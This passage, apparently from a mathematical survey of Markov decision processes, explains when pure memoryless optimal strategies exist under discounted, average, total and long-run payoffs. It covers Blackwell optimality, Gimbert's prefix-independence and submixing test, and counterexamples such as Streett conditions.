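Let $\sigma$ be a pure memoryless strategy that picks, in each state, an action attaining the maximum in the equation for $w$. Let $z_t$ and $r_t$ be the state and reward at step $t$. For any strategy $\tau$, after any history,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\tau}\big[r_t+d\,w(z_{t+1})\mid\text{history}\big]\le w(z_t).$$

The action $\tau$ picks may depend on the history, but no action gives more than the maximum, and neither does a random choice, because it gives an average over actions. For $\sigma$ the two sides are equal.

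Multiply the inequality by $d^{t-1}$, take expectations and add up the first $k$ steps. The intermediate values of $w$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}^{\tau}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{k}d^{t-1}r_t\Big]\le w(z_1)-d^k\,\mathbb{E}^{\tau}[w(z_{k+1})].$$

Since $w$ is bounded, the last term tends to 0 as $k$ grows. So from every starting state $z_1$, $\tau$ earns at most $w(z_1)$ and $\sigma$ earns exactly $w(z_1)$. Hence $\sigma$ is optimal and $w$ is the value. At $d=0.9$, for example, staying in $s$ once and playing optimally afterwards earns $1+0.9\cdot24.5\approx23.1$, about 1.5 less than playing optimally from the start.

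The argument goes back to two-player games. Solan and Vieille (2015) recount in *Stochastic games* that Shapley's 1953 paper introduced stochastic games and proved that they have a stationary equilibrium. When both players move at the same time, optimal memoryless strategies may have to randomise. With a single player they can be pure, and *Smoothed analysis of deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games* (2024) credits Bellman with a method for finding such a strategy.

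Shapley's games stop with some probability at every step instead of using a discount factor. If play continues after each step with probability $d$, the player collects the reward of step $t$ with probability $d^{t-1}$, so the expected total before stopping is the discounted sum. Gimbert and Zielonka use this correspondence in *Limits of Multi–Discounted Markov Decision Processes* to restate Shapley's theorem for one player. In their version each state can have its own discount factor, and a pure memoryless optimum still exists. The contraction proof still works, with the largest discount factor in place of $d$. Blackwell's *Discounted dynamic programming* (1965) extended the theory to infinite state spaces, and *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (2023) gives a self-contained proof for models with continuous states, such as inventory or savings problems.

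### One strategy for every discount factor near 1

In *Discrete dynamic programming* (1962), Blackwell turned to the undiscounted case. The abstract, reproduced by Celebratio Mathematica, calls this case "substantially more difficult" and treats it as a limit of discounted problems. This led to the notion now called Blackwell optimality, which requires a strategy to be optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1.

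To see why a pure memoryless strategy of this kind exists, let $P$ be the transition matrix of any pure memoryless strategy and $r$ its vector of rewards. The strategy's discounted payoffs are the entries of $(I-dP)^{-1}r$, and each entry is a ratio of two polynomials in $d$. The difference between the payoffs of two such strategies from the same state is also a ratio of polynomials, so it is either always zero or zero for only finitely many values of $d$. Since there are finitely many strategies and states, there is some $d_0<1$ above which none of these differences changes sign. A pure memoryless strategy that is optimal for one discount factor above $d_0$ is therefore optimal for every discount factor between $d_0$ and 1.

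In the stay/go arena, going beats staying by

$$\frac{3d}{(2-d)(1-d)}-\frac1{1-d}=\frac{4d-2}{(2-d)(1-d)},$$

which is positive for all $d$ between $1/2$ and 1, so "go" is Blackwell optimal. In other arenas the best action can change more than once. Suppose a player chooses between the rewards 3, 0, 16 and the rewards 0, 16, 0, with nothing afterwards. The difference in discounted reward is $3-16d+16d^2=(4d-1)(4d-3)$. The first option is better below $d=1/4$ and above $d=3/4$, and the second is better in between. A strategy that is optimal at $d=0.7$ may thus fail to be Blackwell optimal, even though 0.7 looks fairly close to 1.

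Blackwell also studied a weaker property that he called near optimality, which requires the gap between the strategy's discounted payoff and the best one to tend to 0 as $d$ tends to 1. Taking a reward of 1 tomorrow when the same reward is available today loses $1-d$, so it is nearly optimal but not Blackwell optimal. Jonsson (2017) lists other names for near optimality, including 1-optimality, 0-discount optimality and bias optimality.

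### From discounted to average reward

A Blackwell-optimal pure memoryless strategy $\sigma$ is also optimal for the long-run average reward. For $d$ near 1, its discounted payoff from state $z$ has the form

$$\frac{g(z)}{1-d}+h(z)+\text{a term that tends to }0,$$

where $g(z)$ is the long-run average reward and $h(z)$ records the lasting advantage or disadvantage of starting in $z$. In the stay/go arena $g=3$ in both states, $h(u)=0$ and $h(s)=-6$. The player needs two attempts on average to leave $s$, and each attempt forgoes a reward of 3.

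Suppose first that $g$ is the same in all states. Substituting the expansion into the optimality equation and letting $d$ tend to 1 gives, for every action,

$$r(z,a)+\sum_{z'}\delta(z,a,z')\,h(z')\le g+h(z),$$

with equality for the action that $\sigma$ picks. Adding up over $k$ steps as before, we get

$$\mathbb{E}^{\tau}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{k}r_t\Big]\le kg+h(z_1)-\mathbb{E}^{\tau}[h(z_{k+1})],$$

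again with equality for $\sigma$. Since $h$ is bounded, dividing by $k$ shows that no strategy has a long-run expected average above $g$. If $g$ differs between states, an action may lead to states with a lower average. Adding a sufficiently large multiple of $g$ to $h$ restores the inequality for such actions, and the sum goes through with $g(z_1)$ in place of $g$.

Neyman also proves that, for some constant $C$, the expected total of $\sigma$ over $k$ steps is within $C$ of the best possible, for every $k$ and every starting state. The same $\sigma$ is optimal under all the definitions of average reward compared earlier. (The interleaving test for long-run payoffs gives another proof that a pure memoryless optimum exists.)

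The converse is false. Add to $s$ an action "dawdle", which gives reward 0 and reaches $u$ with probability $1/4$ instead of $1/2$. Always dawdling also has a long-run average reward of 3, but for every positive discount factor its discounted reward is lower than that of always going.

### A finite horizon needs a clock

Now suppose the player maximises the undiscounted total over a fixed number of steps. Let $T_k$ be the best expected total from $s$ with $k$ steps left. Then $T_0=0$ and

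$$T_k=\max\Big(1+T_{k-1},\ \tfrac12T_{k-1}+\tfrac12\cdot3(k-1)\Big).$$

| Steps left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay now, then play optimally | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Go now, then play optimally | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6.5 | 9.25 |

With one step left, the player should stay, since there is no time to benefit from reaching $u$. With two steps left the actions tie, and with three or more the player should go. Over three steps the optimal plan earns 4, while always staying earns 3 and always going earns 3.75. A memoryless randomized strategy can't earn 4 either, because the player would have to go with certainty at the first step and stay with certainty at the last, and with positive probability the player is in $s$ at both.

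The player has to remember only the number of steps left. For a horizon of $N$ steps, a counter with $N+1$ values is enough, so the strategy needs only finite memory. If the arena is enlarged so that each state also records the number of steps left, a pure memoryless strategy suffices. Rosenberg and colleagues note similarly that a player who cannot see the state has an optimal pure strategy for $N$ stages that depends only on the stage number and the current belief.

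The word "memoryless" can be confusing here. Blackwell's *Memoryless strategies in finite-stage dynamic programming* (1964) examines whether someone who observes a pair $(x,y)$ and then earns $u(y,a)$ from action $a$ gains anything by letting $a$ depend on $x$. According to the abstract in Celebratio Mathematica, they gain nothing if the pair comes from a known distribution. If $x$ is the past and $y$ the current state, the player can forget the past at each stage. But future income depends on the stage, so the chosen action may too, and a strategy that is memoryless in this sense may still need a clock.

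In the stay/go arena, a clock adds little to the total reward when the horizon is long. Solving the recursion gives $T_k=3k-6+8\cdot2^{-k}$ for $k\ge1$, while always going earns $3k-6+6\cdot2^{-k}$. The difference, $2^{1-k}$, is the probability of still being in $s$ at the last step times the reward of 1 for staying there.

### Total reward and the signs of rewards

Without a horizon or a discount factor, the total reward can be infinite. In the stay/go arena both actions give an infinite total, so the total does not distinguish between them. Subtracting 3 from every reward makes the totals differ. Staying then gives $-2$, going gives $-3$, and $u$ gives 0. Always going has an expected total of $-6$, and always staying has a total of $-\infty$.

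The optimality equation for total reward is the old one with $d=1$, but the map is no longer a contraction. Adding a constant to a solution gives another solution, since both sides rise by the same amount. The inequality from the discounted proof becomes

$$\mathbb{E}^{\tau}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{k}r_t\Big]\le w(z_1)-\mathbb{E}^{\tau}[w(z_{k+1})],$$

and nothing forces the last term to vanish. The signs of the rewards determine how much of the proof survives. If no reward is negative, any finite non-negative solution $w$ is an upper bound on what every strategy can earn, but a strategy that picks maximising actions may earn less. If no reward is positive and $w$ is the value, then $-w(z_{k+1})\ge0$, so a strategy that picks maximising actions earns at least $w(z_1)$ and is optimal. Other solutions of the equation may lie below the value in this case, so the player has to start from the right one.

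In a finite arena, some pure memoryless strategy is Blackwell optimal, meaning that it is at least as good as every other strategy for all $d$ near 1. If all rewards have the same sign, this strategy also maximises the expected total reward, because the expected discounted sum converges to the expected total as $d$ rises to 1, by monotone convergence. The same reasoning works for mixed signs if the expected sum of absolute rewards is finite under every strategy. Hordijk studies this case in *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, after Blackwell's work on non-negative rewards and Strauch's on non-positive ones.

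Some such condition is necessary. Suppose a player can either quit with the current total or bet on a fair coin that pays $+1$ or $-1$ and then choose again. The payoff of each play is the lower limit of its running total. Always quitting earns 0, and always betting earns $-\infty$, because the running total falls below every bound infinitely often. A player who bets until the total reaches 100 and then quits earns 100 with probability 1. This strategy needs unlimited memory, since the total can fall arbitrarily far before it reaches 100.

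Reachability and safety are special cases of total reward. For reaching a target, the first visit to the target gives reward 1 and ends the play, and all other rewards are 0. The expected total reward is then the probability of reaching the target. For avoiding a forbidden state, the first visit to that state gives reward $-1$ instead. Both goals therefore have pure memoryless optimal strategies in every finite arena, but choosing actions that attain the maximum in the optimality equation guarantees an optimal strategy only for avoidance. If the player wants to reach $u$ in the stay/go arena, the value of $s$ is 1 and both actions attain the maximum, but a player who always stays never reaches $u$.

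Infinite arenas may have no optimal strategy. Orkin's *On Stationary Policies* (1974) recalls Blackwell's theorem that, with countably many states and non-negative rewards, if any strategy is optimal, then some memoryless strategy is optimal.

### What the argument asks of a preference order

The discounted proof uses numbers, but much of it needs only comparisons. Mitten's *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* (1974) replaces the real-valued objective with preference relations and gives conditions under which backward recursion still finds an optimal sequence of decisions. In Colaço Carr and colleagues' description of the model, each state has a preference between "intermediate policies", or plans for the rest of the process.

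The central requirement for such a recursion is monotonicity. If plan $A$ is at least as good as plan $B$ from the next state on, then a given action followed by $A$ must be at least as good as the same action followed by $B$. Furukawa and Iwamoto identify monotonicity and recursiveness as the basis of Bellman's principle of optimality, by which the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal. Recursiveness means that the payoff of a play can be computed from the first move and the payoff of the rest.

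With chance, monotonicity has to hold for lotteries as well as for single plays. Suppose the payoff is the lowest reward seen during the play. Without chance, improving the rest of a play never lowers its payoff. Suppose also that a player can choose between a sure reward of 2 forever and an even chance of 0 forever or 5 forever. A player who has seen nothing below 5 should gamble, because the expected payoff is 2.5 instead of 2. A player who has already seen a 1 should take the sure option, which gives 1, while the gamble gives only $1/2$ on average. The best plan from the same state therefore depends on the past, even though the payoff is recursive and monotone on single plays.

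For a memoryless strategy to suffice, the ranking of plans from a state must also stay the same over time. A finite horizon violates this, and discounting can too when two reward streams have different discount factors. Suppose a player adds up two streams with discount factors 0.9 and 0.5 per step, and in some state chooses once between 1 unit of the first reward and 2 units of the second. The second is better at the start of play (2 against 1), but the first is better two steps later (0.81 against 0.5). So no pure memoryless strategy is optimal both from this state and from a state two steps earlier.

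An infinite horizon also requires a condition on limits. In the reachability example, staying $n$ times and then going is optimal for every $n$, but staying for ever is not. Under discounting, the contraction property excludes such cases because what happens after step $n$ matters less as $n$ grows. In Furukawa and Iwamoto's more general setting, a Lipschitz condition guarantees that an optimal strategy exists and that the optimality equation has a solution. Sobel (1975) extended the ordinal approach to infinite horizons and showed, for the preferences he considered, that an optimal strategy exists exactly when some stationary strategy is optimal. *Axioms and Examples Related to Ordinal Dynamic Programming* later generalised several of Sobel's results.

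Kreps (1977) dropped the assumption that utility is a sum. In *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, I*, the player maximises the expectation of an arbitrary utility function on the whole sequence of states, and Kreps generalises the optimality equations to match. The sequel, *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, II*, requires the preference structure to be stationary and examines when memoryless strategies are optimal. Its results cover utilities that converge from above or below as the play unfolds, much as total rewards of one sign do. Kreps shows by example that this definition of stationarity is inadequate for generalisations of average reward.

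## Long-run payoffs: the test by prefix-independence and submixing

The proofs for discounted and total reward add up the payoff step by step, which doesn't work for long-run payoffs because no single step affects them. Blackwell's method treats the average reward as a limit of discounted rewards, but a payoff such as the highest reward seen infinitely often needs a different argument. In 2007 Gimbert proved a theorem that covers both payoffs. Let $f$ be a bounded measurable payoff function on the infinite sequences over a finite set of colours. If $f$ is prefix-independent and submixing, then every finite one-player stochastic arena has a pure memoryless strategy that is optimal for $f$.

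Measurability only ensures that expected payoffs are defined. The other two conditions concern only colour sequences, so we can check them without looking at any arena, strategy or probability.

### The two conditions

A payoff function is prefix-independent if $f(xw)=f(w)$ for every finite sequence $x$ and every infinite sequence $w$. The long-run average is prefix-independent. For example, 9, 9, 9, 0, 0, 0, … has average 0, just like 0, 0, 0, …. The discounted sum is not, because 1, 0, 0, … is worth more than 0, 0, 0, ….

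Gimbert and Kelmendi (2018), in *Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional*, point out that this condition is stronger than ignoring changes to finitely many colours. Suppose the player wins if the colours at positions 0, 2, 4, … are all the same from some point on. Changing finitely many colours doesn't affect the result, but deleting one can. The sequence $a,b,a,c,a,b,a,c,\ldots$ wins, but without its first colour it loses, because the even positions then hold $b,c,b,c,\ldots$. A player with this goal may have to act differently in the same state at odd and even times.

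For the second condition, cut two infinite sequences into finite non-empty pieces, $u=u_0u_1u_2\ldots$ and $v=v_0v_1v_2\ldots$, and interleave them. The payoff is submixing if, however we cut,

$$f(u_0v_0u_1v_1u_2v_2\ldots)\le\max\{f(u),f(v)\}.$$

Let $u=0,4,0,4,\ldots$, with average 2, and $v=1,1,1,\ldots$, with average 1. Alternating two letters of $u$ with three of $v$ gives 0, 4, 1, 1, 1, 0, 4, 1, 1, 1, …, whose average of $7/5$ is better than that of $v$ but worse than that of $u$.

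The goal of seeing both $a$ and $b$ infinitely often fails the condition, because $a,a,a,\ldots$ and $b,b,b,\ldots$ both lose but their interleaving $a,b,a,b,\ldots$ wins. The opposite goal, seeing at least one of the two letters only finitely often, passes, because a letter that occurs only finitely often in the interleaving also occurs only finitely often in $u$ and in $v$. The test can therefore give different answers for maximising and minimising the same probability.

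### Four payoffs that pass

Let $w$ be an interleaving of $u$ and $v$. A colour occurs infinitely often in $w$ exactly when it occurs infinitely often in $u$ or in $v$. This makes it easy to check whether three of the standard payoffs are submixing.

The limsup payoff is the highest reward seen infinitely often, and for $w$ it equals the larger of the limsup payoffs of $u$ and $v$. The liminf payoff is the lowest reward seen infinitely often, and for $w$ it equals the smaller of the liminf payoffs of $u$ and $v$. In both cases, the payoff of $w$ is at most the larger of the payoffs of $u$ and $v$, so both payoffs are submixing.

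In a parity condition, the colours are whole numbers called priorities. In Gimbert's version, the player wins if the highest priority seen infinitely often is odd; other authors use even. For example, if priority 2 marks a failure, 1 marks progress and 0 marks everything else, the player wins by making progress infinitely often and failing only finitely often. Parity is submixing because, when $w$ wins, its highest recurring priority is odd and is also the highest recurring priority of $u$ or of $v$, so that sequence wins too.

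The average takes slightly more work. Suppose that the first $n$ letters of $w$ consist of $k$ letters from $u$ and $n-k$ from $v$, and write $A_k(u)$ for the average of the first $k$ letters of $u$. When $k$ and $n-k$ are both positive,

$$A_n(w)=\frac kn\,A_k(u)+\frac{n-k}{n}\,A_{n-k}(v)\le\max\{A_k(u),\,A_{n-k}(v)\},$$

because a weighted average never exceeds the larger of the two numbers. As $n$ grows, so do $k$ and $n-k$. Taking upper limits on both sides gives

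$$\limsup_n A_n(w)\le\max\Big\{\limsup_k A_k(u),\ \limsup_k A_k(v)\Big\}.$$

All four payoffs are prefix-independent, so each has a pure memoryless optimal strategy in every finite arena. These results were known before 2007, but their proofs had little in common. For the average payoff alone, Gimbert cites one proof that uses martingales and another that uses discounted rewards. Such proofs were also easy to get wrong. Gimbert and Kelmendi recount that Gillette's 1957 proof for two players contained a mistake, which Liggett and Lippman later repaired.

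### Why the theorem holds

Gimbert argues by induction on $\sum_s(|A(s)|-1)$, the number of actions beyond the required one per state. If this number is 0, the player has only one strategy, and it is pure and memoryless.

Otherwise, some state $s$ offers at least two actions. Split them into two non-empty groups. Let $M_0$ be the arena in which only the first group is available at $s$, and $M_1$ the arena in which only the second is. Both have fewer actions than the original arena, so by induction each has an optimal pure memoryless strategy. Let $v_0$ and $v_1$ be the values of $s$ in the two arenas. The main step is to show that

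$$\mathrm{val}(s)=\max\{v_0,v_1\},$$

which means that a player who starts at $s$ gains nothing from using both groups. The value cannot be lower than the right-hand side, because every strategy in $M_0$ or $M_1$ is also a strategy in the original arena. To see that it cannot be higher, take any strategy $\sigma$ that starts at $s$, and consider separately the plays that eventually stop returning to $s$ and those that return for ever.

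**Plays that stop returning.** Suppose the last visit to $s$ comes after a history $h$, and the player takes action $a$ there. A new strategy always takes $a$ at $s$ and then imitates what $\sigma$ does after $h$ and $a$. Whenever the play returns to $s$, the player forgets the cycle just completed and starts again. If each attempt escapes from $s$ with probability $e>0$, the first $n$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-e)^n$, so the play eventually escapes with probability 1. After the last visit, the play has the same distribution as under $\sigma$, given that $\sigma$ takes $a$ after $h$ and never returns to $s$. By prefix-independence, the expected payoffs are also equal. The new strategy uses only one action at $s$, so it belongs to $M_0$ or $M_1$ and earns at most $\max\{v_0,v_1\}$. Averaging over all $h$ and $a$ gives the same bound on the expected payoff under $\sigma$, given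 that the play stops returning to $s$.

**Plays that return for ever.** Cut such a play at each visit to $s$. Every piece is a cycle that begins with an action from one of the two groups. Let $\Pi_0$ consist of the cycles that begin with an action from the first group, in their original order, and let $\Pi_1$ consist of the others. If the player uses one group only finitely often, the play agrees with the projection for the other group after some finite beginning, so the payoffs are equal. If the player uses both groups infinitely often, the play is an interleaving of $\Pi_0$ and $\Pi_1$, and submixing gives

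$$f(\text{play})\le\max\{f(\Pi_0),f(\Pi_1)\}.$$

We still have to show that, with probability 1, an infinite $\Pi_0$ that returns to $s$ infinitely often has payoff at most $v_0$, and likewise for $\Pi_1$. Erasing cycles does not affect how chance picks the next state in the cycles that remain. A player in $M_0$ can therefore reproduce $\Pi_0$ by choosing each action with the conditional probability that $\Pi_0$ continues with it. Every set of infinite plays is then at least as likely in $M_0$ as for $\Pi_0$, and can be more likely because $\Pi_0$ sometimes breaks off. So we only need to know that in $M_0$, under any strategy, a play that returns to $s$ infinitely often has payoff at most $v_0$ with probability 1.

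This fact follows from Lévy's zero-one law, by which the expected payoff given the first $n$ steps converges with probability 1 to the payoff of the play. Prefix-independence implies that, at each visit to $s$, this expectation equals what the rest of the strategy would earn if play started at $s$, which is at most $v_0$. If the play visits $s$ infinitely often, the limit is therefore also at most $v_0$. Gimbert and Kelmendi use Lévy's law in this way for two players. Gimbert's original proof starts with Markov chains, where the event that the payoff exceeds the value is independent of every history and so has probability 0 or 1. It then extends the result to all arenas by a further induction.

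Now suppose $v_0\ge v_1$, and let $\sigma_0$ be an optimal pure memoryless strategy in $M_0$. It is optimal from $s$ in the original arena, but we still have to show that it is optimal from every other state $t$. Take any strategy from $t$ and change it so that the player switches to $\sigma_0$ on reaching $s$. By prefix-independence, this change cannot lower the expected payoff. The changed strategy never uses the second group, so it is a strategy in $M_0$, where $\sigma_0$ does at least as well. This completes the induction.

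### The lower average fails the test but needs no memory

If the payoff is the lower limit of the averages instead of the upper limit, the weighted-average inequality still holds for every $n$, but the conclusion does not follow. The average of $u$ may be high when the average of $v$ is low, and vice versa, so the larger of the two can stay high even though each repeatedly drops to a low value.

The blocks of length $k!$ that illustrated the two readings of average reward provide an example. Let

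$$u=1,\ 0,0,\ 1,1,1,1,1,1,\ \ldots\qquad v=0,\ 1,1,\ 0,0,0,0,0,0,\ \ldots$$

where the next blocks have 24 letters, then 120, and so on. The averages of both sequences come arbitrarily close to 0 again and again, so both have payoff 0. Interleaved letter by letter, they give 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …. Each pair of letters adds up to 1, so the average converges to $1/2$. The payoff is not submixing.

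Pure memoryless strategies are still enough because a pure memoryless strategy that is optimal for the upper average is also optimal for the lower one, as shown earlier.

The same comparison works for another payoff $g$ if some payoff $f$ passes the test, is never below $g$, and equals $g$ with probability 1 under every pure memoryless strategy. *One-Counter Stochastic Games* (Brázdil, Brožek and Etessami, 2010) uses it for a player who maximises the probability that the lower average is positive. This goal differs from maximising the expected average. For example, an even chance of 0 forever or 3 forever has a higher expected average than a sure reward of 1 forever, but a lower probability of a positive average.

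### Other payoffs that the test misses

Gimbert and Kelmendi describe a payoff for which memory is useless in a more extreme way. The player gets 0 if the colour sequence ends like

$$a\,b^2\,a\,b^4\,a\,b^6\ldots,$$

where $b^k$ stands for $k$ copies of $b$, and gets 1 otherwise. In a finite arena, any memoryless strategy produces a Markov chain in which, if $a$ keeps occurring, some gap between consecutive $a$'s recurs for ever. In the forbidden sequence the gaps keep growing. So every memoryless strategy earns 1 with probability 1, and all of them are optimal. But the payoff is not submixing. Interleaving the forbidden sequence with itself letter by letter gives $a^2b^4a^2b^8\ldots$, which is worth 1, while both ingredients are worth 0.

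This payoff becomes harder to handle when an opponent controls some of the states. Gimbert and Kelmendi construct a two-player game in which the opponent can force the forbidden sequence against any pure memoryless strategy, although the first player can win with memory or by randomising. They also prove that if a payoff is prefix-independent and submixing, the maximising player has a pure memoryless optimal strategy even against an opponent. Because the test guarantees this stronger result, some payoffs must fail it even though pure memoryless strategies are enough for them in one-player arenas.

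A third group of examples involves a counter that changes by $-1$, 0 or 1 with each move and can go below 0 here. The player cares about the counter's long-run behaviour. In *One-Counter Markov Decision Processes*, Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2009) mention that a counter can represent the length of a queue or the wealth of a gambler.

| The player wants the counter to | Submixing? | Pure memoryless optimum in every finite arena? |
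|---|---|---|
| fall below every bound | Yes | Yes |
| not tend to $+\infty$ | Yes | Yes |
| tend to $+\infty$ | No | Yes |
| stay above some bound | No | Yes |

The first two rows follow from Gimbert's theorem. The counter for an interleaving is the sum of the counters for its two parts, so it can fall below every bound only if one of those counters does. Gimbert and Kelmendi cite this first goal as an example that is not submixing, but the examples they need are in the last two rows.

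For the last row, we use a sequence in which round $n$ consists of $n$ rises followed by $n$ falls, so the counter never goes below 0. We split this sequence into $u$ and $v$. In odd-numbered rounds, the rises go to $v$ and the falls to $u$, and in even-numbered rounds the reverse. After successive rounds, the counter for $u$ is $-1,1,-2,2,-3,\ldots$ and the counter for $v$ is $1,-1,2,-2,3,\ldots$. Both counters fall below every bound, so $u$ and $v$ are losing sequences that combine into a winning one.

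For the third row, we repeat the changes $+1,+1,-1$, so the counter tends to $+\infty$. We send all the falls to one part and all the rises to the other until the first part's counter is back at 0, then swap the roles and keep alternating. Each part's counter returns to 0 infinitely often, so neither tends to $+\infty$.

Comparing this goal with a positive average does not help, because a counter can tend to $+\infty$ so slowly that its average change is 0. Brázdil, Brožek and Etessami therefore give a direct proof. An earlier result of Gimbert and Horn lets them assume that the value is 1 in every state and that some pure strategy $\tau$ attains it. Choose $m$ and $n$ so that, with probability at least $1/4$, the counter rises by $4m$ within $n$ steps without first falling by $m$. The player follows $\tau$ until the counter has risen by $4m$ or fallen by $m$, or until $n$ steps have passed,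 and then forgets everything and starts again. The expected gain per round is at least

$$\tfrac14\cdot4m-\tfrac34\cdot m=\tfrac m4>0.$$

Each round has bounded length, so this strategy needs only finite memory. By the theory of random walks, the counter tends to $+\infty$ with probability 1.

We can then remove the remaining memory one state at a time. Suppose the player keeps returning to a state $t$ with different memory contents. Since the counter rises in the long run, at least one of these contents gives a positive expected gain before the next visit to $t$. If the player always acts at $t$ as if the memory had that content, the counter still tends to $+\infty$. Repeating this for every state leaves a pure memoryless strategy.

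### Building new payoffs

Several ways of combining payoffs preserve both conditions, as does a non-decreasing change of scale, so a complicated payoff often need not be checked from scratch. However, a weighted sum of two submixing payoffs need not be submixing. For example, suppose the player earns $1/2$ for seeing $a$ infinitely often and another $1/2$ for seeing $b$ infinitely often. Each part is prefix-independent and submixing, but $a,b,a,b,\ldots$ is worth 1, while the sequences it interleaves, $a,a,a,\ldots$ and $b,b,b,\ldots$, are worth only $1/2$ each. In the three-state arena, always going left earns $1/2$ and alternating earns 1.

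Mixing with the liminf payoff is safe. Gimbert shows that if $f$ passes the test, so does

$$\lambda f+(1-\lambda)\liminf\qquad\text{for every }\lambda\in[0,1].$$

To see why, suppose that $f(u)\ge f(v)$. Then $f(w)\le f(u)$ by submixing. Every reward that recurs in $u$ also recurs in $w$, so the liminf of $w$ is at most that of $u$. So neither term of the sum is higher for $w$ than for $u$. With limsup as $f$ and $\lambda=1/2$, the payoff is the average of the highest and lowest rewards that recur. A steady reward of 6 is worth 6, while alternating between 10 and 0 is worth 5.

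Taking a maximum also preserves submixing. If each $f_i$ is submixing, then $f_i(w)$ is at most the larger of $f_i(u)$ and $f_i(v)$, so $\max_i f_i(w)$ is at most the larger of $\max_i f_i(u)$ and $\max_i f_i(v)$. Gimbert and Kelmendi apply this to a player who receives several kinds of reward and wants at least one of the upper averages to be non-negative. This goal passes the test, but the goal of making all the averages positive does not.

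Gimbert's third construction, the hierarchical product, gives some colours precedence over others. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be payoffs on disjoint colour sets $C_0$ and $C_1$. If colours from $C_0$ occur infinitely often, the product's payoff is $f_0$ of the sequence left after deleting all other colours. Otherwise, it is $f_1$ of the sequence left after deleting the finitely many occurrences of colours from $C_0$. The product passes the test if both payoffs do. When colours from $C_0$ recur in both $u$ and $v$, submixing of $f_0$ gives the inequality. When they recur in only one of them, say $u$, the sequences of $C_0$ colours in $w$ and $u$ differ only in a finite prefix, so $w$ and $u$ have equal payoffs by prefix-independence of $f_0$. When they recur in neither, submixing of $f_1$ gives the inequality.

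Parity is itself such a product, taken from the highest priority down, in which each odd priority contributes the constant payoff 1 and each even priority the constant payoff 0. Replacing these constants with averages gives the priority mean payoff, the average of only the rewards that come with the highest recurring priority. If moves of priority 2 give reward 1 and moves of priority 1 give reward 5, a player who keeps using both kinds forever gets 1, and one who eventually stops using moves of priority 2 gets 5.

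Another product models forbidden moves, with $f_0$ a constant penalty below every reward and $f_1$ the average. The player then wants a high average but must make forbidden moves only finitely often. A pure memoryless strategy is enough for this.

### Rewards per unit of cost

The average reward assigns every step the same cost. In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Surveillance Tasks*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2024) give the example of a cleaning robot that should collect a lot of rubbish while using little energy. They measure its efficiency by the long-run ratio of total reward to total cost, where every action has a positive cost.

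Suppose the robot repeatedly chooses between an action that collects 3 units for 2 units of energy and one that collects 8 units for 10 units of energy. The second has the higher average reward, but the first is more efficient, with a ratio of 1.5 against 0.8. Alternating gives $11/12\approx0.92$, which lies between the two. In general, if the parts of $w$ that come from $u$ and $v$ have rewards $r_u,r_v$ and costs $c_u,c_v$ so far, then

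$$\frac{r_u+r_v}{c_u+c_v}=\frac{c_u}{c_u+c_v}\cdot\frac{r_u}{c_u}+\frac{c_v}{c_u+c_v}\cdot\frac{r_v}{c_v}\le\max\Big\{\frac{r_u}{c_u},\frac{r_v}{c_v}\Big\}.$$

This is the weighted-average inequality again, with costs in place of numbers of steps. Since the total cost grows without bound, a finite prefix does not affect the limit. The upper limit of the ratio therefore passes the test.

Some applications call for a low ratio and allow costs of zero. In *Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives*, von Essen and Jobstmann (2011) consider a server that can acknowledge only one of two clients at a time. The server should minimise the number of requests per useful acknowledgement. One client sends a request with probability $1/2$ at every step, while the other becomes more likely to repeat a request if the server ignores it. For minimisation, the submixing inequality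 has to point the other way: interleaving must never give a ratio below the smaller of the two. Von Essen and Jobstmann add 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and show that

$$\frac{x_u+x_v}{1+y_u+y_v}\ge\min\Big\{\frac{x_u}{1+y_u},\ \frac{x_v}{1+y_v}\Big\}$$

for all non-negative totals $x_u,x_v$ of requests and $y_u,y_v$ of useful acknowledgements. The ratio can be infinite, but since it is never negative, Gimbert's proof still works. "Memoryless" here refers to an arena whose states already record the clients' behaviour and any request still waiting for an answer, so the finished server may have to store this information.

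Chen and colleagues also require the robot to visit certain target states infinitely often, so the theorem no longer covers the goal. Suppose ordinary work has efficiency 1 and each visit to a target uses energy and earns nothing. A sequence without visits violates the requirement, and a sequence of only visits has efficiency 0. Interleaving the two, with ever longer stretches of work between visits, satisfies the requirement and has efficiency 1. A player with finite memory who keeps visiting the targets must visit them with positive frequency, which keeps the efficiency below 1. Chen and colleagues therefore look for a memoryless strategy that comes within a chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best efficiency. In an arena where every state can be reached from every other, they take an efficient strategy and, at each step, follow a second strategy instead with a small probability $\delta$. The second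 strategy visits every state infinitely often, so the mixture does too, and its efficiency approaches the optimum as $\delta$ tends to 0.

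## Goals that force the player to alternate: counterexamples without chance

Suppose an arena has a single state and two loops, one coloured $a$ and the other $b$. As in the three-state arena, the player wants to see both colours infinitely often, but here nothing is random. The two pure memoryless strategies, always taking $a$ and always taking $b$, win with probability 0. Alternating between the loops wins with probability 1 and needs one bit of memory. This is the smallest possible example, because a player with one state and one action has no choice to make.

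This is the goal that failed the submixing test. Most of the goals below also fail it, but the memory they require ranges from one bit to an unbounded counter.

### Several colours that must recur

If the state has $k$ loops and the player wants to see every colour infinitely often, a pure strategy needs at least $k$ memory states, because in a one-state arena the memory alone determines the action. Taking the loops in a fixed order uses exactly $k$. The same plan works in any arena where the player can get from every state to every other. The player uses a pure memoryless strategy to reach one target, switches to the next target on arrival, and starts again after the last. The player only has to remember the current target.

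A Streett condition generalises this goal. It is a list of pairs of colour sets, read as requests and responses, and the player wins if, for every pair whose requests recur for ever, the responses also recur for ever. Its negation is a Rabin condition, which the player wins if, for at least one pair, the requests recur for ever but the responses do not. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017) recalls that in finite arenas pure memoryless strategies are enough for Rabin conditions but not for Streett conditions. Gimbert's test explains why they are enough for Rabin conditions. If an interleaving of $u$ and $v$ satisfies a Rabin condition through some pair, that pair's requests recur for ever in $u$ or in $v$, and its responses recur for ever in neither, so $u$ or $v$ satisfies the condition on its own.

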